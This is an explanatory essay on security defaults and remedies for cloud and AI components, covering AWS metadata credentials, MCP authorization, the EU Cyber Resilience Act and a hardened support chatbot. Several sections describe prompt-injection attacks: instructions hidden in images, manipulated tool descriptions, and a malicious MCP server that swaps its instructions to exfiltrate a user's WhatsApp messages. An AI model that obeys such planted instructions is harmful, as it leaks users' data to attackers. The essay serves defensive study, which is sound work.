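AWS added a safer version of its metadata service but left the old one running. The service gives temporary credentials to programs on a rented machine, so developers don't have to write passwords into their code. Only programs on the machine can reach it, but an attacker may be able to trick a web application there into fetching the credentials and passing them on. Padilla suspected this weakness in one MCP server.

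Datadog's 2022 report lists the 2019 breach at the American bank Capital One among the incidents in which attackers used this technique. Later in 2019, AWS released a second version of the service. The original version returns credentials in response to an ordinary web request. *Get the full benefits of IMDSv2 and disable IMDSv1*, by Sivaji and Levinson, explains that in version 2 a program must first use a different type of request to obtain a secret token. An attacker can often make an application fetch an address, but making the application carry out this exchange is much harder.

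Version 2 protects a machine only if the customer turns off version 1. Three years after version 2 was released, 7% of machines required it. The share rose to 21% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and about half in 2025. During this period, AWS began requiring version 2 by default on machines that used one of its popular operating systems, and in March 2024 it let customers require it for all new machines in a region.

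Newer machines were protected much more often. In 2024, 42% of those launched in the previous two weeks required version 2, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. This is consistent with the defaults working, since they apply only to new machines. But companies that replace their machines often may also be more careful about security, so the comparison doesn't prove that the defaults caused the difference.

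Datadog found that 70% of machines had used only version 2, the safer version, in the previous two weeks, more than twice the share that required it. On more than half of those machines, an attacker could still have used the old version, which the owners could have turned off without breaking anything. A developer who saw that all the company's programs used version 2 might reasonably think the machine was protected.

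### A default that leaves keys lying around

Defaults can also make an AI service less secure. Azure Foundry, Microsoft's service for using AI models, automatically creates long-lived keys for each new resource. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that 97% of organisations using Foundry had left this default unchanged, while only 17% of those using Bedrock, AWS's model service, used its long-lived API keys.

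The Azure percentage covers organisations whose developers could use such a key, while the AWS percentage covers those that actually used one. Some Azure customers may rely entirely on safer, short-lived credentials, but their keys still work even if the customers have forgotten them.

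## Which of the earlier remedies work for AI components?

Some remedies for insecure encryption, web APIs and cloud storage try to correct developers' beliefs about security. These include training, warnings, planning and adversarial tests, in which a team attacks its own product. Other remedies, such as secure defaults, narrow permissions, release gates and legal duties, can protect a product even if its developer is wrong about how secure it is.

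Researchers have long disagreed about which kind of remedy to prefer. Ivory (2022), in *The Soft Skills of Software Learning Development*, recounts that two researchers called developers "the enemy" in 2008 and proposed moving security duties from developers to API designers. Ivory objects that API designers are also human and have the same biases. He planned to find out which psychological skills lead to secure code and then teach them, but had not yet tested the teaching.

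His objection is fair, but an API designer who gets one default right protects everyone who uses the API. With AI components, the designer is often another developer in a hurry. The makers of the thousands of MCP servers in the public registry can't all be security experts. The protocol's main software development kits are a better place for a secure default, because so many developers build their servers with them.

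The table gives an AI version of each remedy. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary software.

| Remedy | AI version | Evidence | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach developers how prompt injection works | Developers who knew more vulnerabilities spotted more | Most of Park's students had taken a security course, and nearly all handed in insecure code |
| Warnings | Show a message when a tool accepts any email address | 73% of developers fixed insecure encryption code after a warning, against 5% without one | A warning covers only mistakes its author foresaw |
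| Planning | List what an attacker could do before connecting anything | A question about unexpected results nearly tripled scores | Teams with a deadline skip it |
| Adversarial tests | Try planted instructions, forged senders and a second test account | Two researchers found the McHire flaws within hours | Passing covers only the attacks tried |
| Secure defaults | Ship server kits with the login switched on | Many Android apps kept encrypted connections | Developers override defaults that get in their way |
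| Narrow permissions | Issue a token for one customer's record | Sophos connected Drift to less and exposed less | Some tools offer only broad access |
| Release gates | Block the launch until set tests pass | Google Play blocked 2 of 18 unsafe apps | A gate stops only what it recognises |
| Legal duties | Make companies vet the components they use | None yet | Most of the EU's new duties start in December 2027 |

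Adversarial tests can also change managers' beliefs. Practitioners told Rahman and colleagues that seeing a real attack in an internal exercise is often what persuades executives to pay for security.

### A check that runs by itself

Mousavi's encryption task contains a small test of secure defaults. Java checks a certificate's issuer by default, and nearly all the developers left that check in place. They had to add the hostname check themselves, and none did. Mousavi and colleagues conclude that API designers should make the secure choice the easy one.

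The conditions in Mousavi's experiment favoured the default. The server's certificate was already installed on every machine, so the check never caused the errors that often lead developers to turn validation off. A login on an MCP server would make the first demonstration fail until someone set up tokens. Nobody appears to have tested a kit with the login switched on. It would probably protect many servers whose developers never think about security, but more developers might switch the login off than turned off validation in the experiment.

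One way to reduce such friction is a "paved path", Rahman's practitioners' term for a ready-made secure way to do a common job. The retailer could keep an email function that sends only to the address on file. If using it is less work than writing a new one, a developer in a hurry has a selfish reason to choose the safe version.

### What do the MCP rules require?

AI components resemble earlier software most closely in logins, keys and permissions. Tabata (2026) says in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that MCP's July 2026 revision contains no fundamentally new authorization concepts and mostly clarifies how established OAuth practice applies. The earlier remedies should therefore work in these areas.

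The Model Context Protocol divides security duties among several programs, and therefore among their developers. The MCP server must reject tokens meant for other services and must not pass them on. The client, which connects an AI system to the server, must specify which server it wants a token for and should request only the permissions it needs. The authorization server must follow the security requirements of the draft OAuth 2.1 standard.

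But authorization is still optional. Even servers reached over the web only "should" follow these rules, which in technical standards means a developer can depart from them for a good reason.

A client can also follow the rules and end up with too much access. If the server doesn't say which permissions a request needs, the client should ask for every permission on the server's published list. This list is meant to contain only the minimum for basic use. If a developer lists every permission instead, clients that follow this rule will ask for all of them.

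The revision does address the most common flaw Zhou and colleagues found, in which servers let anyone register any address for receiving authorization codes. It discourages such self-registration. In the preferred method, a program identifies itself by a web address, where it publishes details that the authorization server can check. Attackers could still publish such a page, but only on their own site, and a good approval screen would show the user that site's name. The old method remains available for compatibility, so it may last as long as the old version of AWS's metadata service has.

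Another new rule in the changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026) forbids clients from reusing their credentials when a server switches to a different authorization server. This helps with one kind of silent drift, but a server can keep its authorization server and change what its tools do. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance published in May, warns that a server users already trust can often change its abilities without asking for approval again. It describes a demonstration in which a malicious server showed harmless instructions at installation, swapped them after its second use, and then got the AI system to reveal the user's WhatsApp messages.

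The revision makes MCP's login rules clearer but gives developers more work, unlike Stenberg's change to libcurl's confusing option, which gave them less. Akamai, which sells security services, credits the revision with removing some old weaknesses, including weak authentication methods. However, applications must now track their own sessions, and Akamai says this leaves developers to build critical security boundaries themselves.

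### Prompt injection has no correct setting

When libcurl's name check is set correctly, a program rejects any certificate with the wrong name, so a developer can test the setting by presenting one. Prompt injection has no equivalent setting, because a model doesn't reliably separate instructions from data. A model that ignores one malicious instruction may still follow a reworded version.

Hao and Tan ran 2,579 tests on four models to measure how often such attacks work. The models performed tasks involving email, documents or cryptocurrency, using MCP servers that reproduced common developer mistakes. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the log of tool calls linked the attacker's content to a leak or an unauthorised action.

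Attacks succeeded in 31.9% of the tests. Instructions hidden in images worked most often (38.7%), followed by malicious servers (34.5%) and manipulated tool descriptions (22.6%). These figures don't estimate the risk to a typical product, because they depend on the servers and attacks the researchers chose. An attacker could also succeed more often by adapting the attack to a particular system.

Hao and Tan then added controls to the servers. An automatic inspection of the tools' descriptions and settings produced 27 findings before the changes and 16 after. The researchers' own score for the remaining risk fell by 60%, from 15.31 to 6.09. But these numbers come from inspecting the servers, so they don't show that attacks became 60% less likely to succeed. The best direct evidence is one case in which an image supplied an attacker's address, which the original server used and the improved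 one blocked.

Defences can also be in the wrong place. Chu reviewed 116 papers and argues that a control in one layer of an AI system can't detect an attack confined to another. For example, a filter on customers' messages won't catch an instruction in a tool's description. Chu sorted the attacks into 28 categories by layer and timing, and found no published defence for seven of them, although researchers had documented attacks in three of those seven. Only 18 of the papers were about defences, and companies may use defences that they haven't published.

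None of the benchmarks Chu found tested attacks that span several sessions. If the retailer's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, someone could plant an instruction in July that took effect in August, and a test of single conversations would miss it.

But a control can stop an attack without detecting it. A rule that lets the email tool send only to the address on file works no matter how the malicious instruction reached the model. Similarly, AWS's block on public buckets works whether the owner made a mistake or followed bad advice. The NSA recommends several limits of this kind, such as isolating each tool from the rest of the system and restricting which outside addresses the AI system can contact. It is more cautious about security proxies that inspect MCP traffic, which it says are still maturing.

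Such limits are harder to apply to more capable products. The retailer's support chatbot needs to write only to existing customers, but a sales assistant has to write to strangers. Its developer can't set the list of recipients in advance, so the assistant's security depends more on the model or on a person who approves each message.

### Can an AI reviewer catch the mistakes?

After their main experiment, Mousavi and colleagues tested whether AI could help developers find their own mistakes. They added a request to the end of each of 38 participants' Copilot chats, asking Copilot to review the code and improve it "based on security best practices".

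On the encryption task, Copilot fixed 13 of the 14 programs that specified an outdated protocol version or none, and the only program that accepted every certificate. It added the missing name check in 42% of cases and gave relevant advice in 45% of the rest. These percentages are consistent with 19 programs, of which Copilot fixed 8, gave advice on 5 and did neither for 6. A developer with one of those 6 could have seen Copilot update the protocol and concluded that the connection was safe, although an impostor could still have intercepted it.

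The review helped less on the OAuth task. Copilot's advice covered protecting secrets and tokens, but not the missing PKCE safeguard, the missing value that ties Google's reply to the user's request, or the failure to authenticate Google's server.

Even a good review helps only if the developer acts on it. During the main experiment, one participant asked Copilot for a security review of his OAuth code and received several recommendations, but didn't fix anything.

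Current models would probably catch much more than this old version of Copilot. AI can also help produce a machine-checkable proof that a program has a particular security property. This is stronger than review because a proof covers every input within its stated limits, while a reviewer can overlook a line.

A proof could still create false assurance if a developer forgets what it covers. If the retailer proved that its email tool sends only to the address on file, that would not show that the address is correct or that the model ignores malicious instructions. A code review would also miss an overly broad permission that an administrator granted on an approval screen.

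Practitioners at Rahman's summit worried that relying on AI output might weaken people's own reviews. Even if it does, the product may become safer as AI reviewers improve. As an invented example, suppose an AI reviewer misses 40% of flaws, so the developer also checks by hand and finds half of those, leaving 20%. A better AI reviewer that misses only 10% leaves fewer flaws even if the developer stops checking. The product could still be less safe if the flaws that the AI misses are the most dangerous ones.

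### Who has to check the component under EU law?

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act gives the main duties to the manufacturer of the finished product. The manufacturer must "exercise due diligence" to make sure that third-party components, including free, open-source ones, don't compromise the product's security. If the manufacturer finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell whoever makes or maintains the component and deal with the problem in its own product.

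The Act also requires a written assessment of the product's security risks, which the manufacturer must update throughout the support period, usually at least five years. This could help measure how much manufacturers overestimate security, because it records what they believed before anyone attacked the product. But a manufacturer could still fill the assessment with claims too vague for any test to contradict.

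When manufacturers learn that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, they must report it within 24 hours and give more details within 72 hours. They must also inform the affected users. A company that doesn't look for attacks is less likely to learn of any, which weakens the rule. The Act reduces the incentive not to look by stating that a report does not in itself increase the company's liability.

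These reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms. According to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026), they also cover products already on sale, but most of the other duties start only on 11 December 2027. It is therefore too early to know whether the Act makes companies more careful about AI components.

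The European Commission published non-binding guidance on the Act in July 2026. It distinguishes online processing that is part of the product from outside services and components that need due diligence, according to Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Commission Publishes Implementation Guidance*. Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that an earlier draft treated a service that the manufacturer needs but didn't design or commission much like a third-party component. On this reading, a company whose product uses a model running on someone else's machines would have to assess the risks of using that model.

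The Act probably doesn't cover the retailer's chatbot, because the shop runs it on its own website and doesn't sell it as a product. If the shop sold a smart lamp under its own name, with the chatbot in the lamp's app, the Act's duties would probably apply.

### The support chatbot with better protection

Suppose the retailer delays Friday's launch to fix the chatbot, which can still read every customer's record and email any address.

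The developer starts with the permissions. Customers now have to log in, and each chat gets a token that opens only that customer's record, so a successful injection can reach one record instead of all of them. The limit has to be in the token itself. If the token opened every record and only the chatbot's code restricted its use, anyone who stole the token could copy them all, as happened to Drift's clients. Someone who knows a customer's password can still read that customer's record.

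Next, the developer removes the recipient field from the email tool. Ordinary code then sends the message to the customer's address on file, whatever the model writes. An attacker could still change that address first, so the shop also confirms any change with the customer at the old address.

A malicious instruction could still put a phishing link in a genuine company email, so an employee now has to approve each message. If the chatbot sends 300 emails a day and each takes ten seconds to read, the employee spends 50 minutes a day reading them. After a few hundred harmless messages, the employee may start approving them without reading them. The shop could reduce this risk by sending routine emails from a fixed template without approval, so that the employee reads only those that contain text from the model.

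Before testing these changes, the developer writes down what an attacker could make the chatbot do. An important attack missing from this list would suggest ignorance rather than overestimation. The developer then predicts how many of 200 attempts at each attack will succeed, and a colleague carries them out. The results might look like this:

| Attack | Predicted successes | Actual successes |
|---|---|---|
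| Open another customer's record | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Email an address that is not on file | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Get the model to follow a malicious instruction | 4 of 200 | 36 of 200 |

In this invented example, the test found no error in the developer's beliefs about the limits in ordinary code. But the developer expected the model to resist 98% of the malicious instructions, and it resisted only 82%, so they overestimated its security by 16 percentage points.

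A single attack that opened another customer's record or emailed a stranger would have stopped the launch, because it would have revealed a bug that the developer could fix. The team can knowingly accept the risk from the 36 other successful attacks and launch anyway, because the attacker still can't do either of those things. If someone later wants the chatbot to issue refunds, the team will know that nearly one malicious instruction in five got through.

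The colleague may not have thought of the best attack, and the result applies only to the version they tested. The retailer should repeat the test when the provider updates the model or a developer adds a tool.

These changes also don't protect the text the retailer sends to its model provider. The retailer can't secure the provider's machines, but it can send less customer data, for example by replacing each customer's name and address with an order number before the prompt leaves its server.
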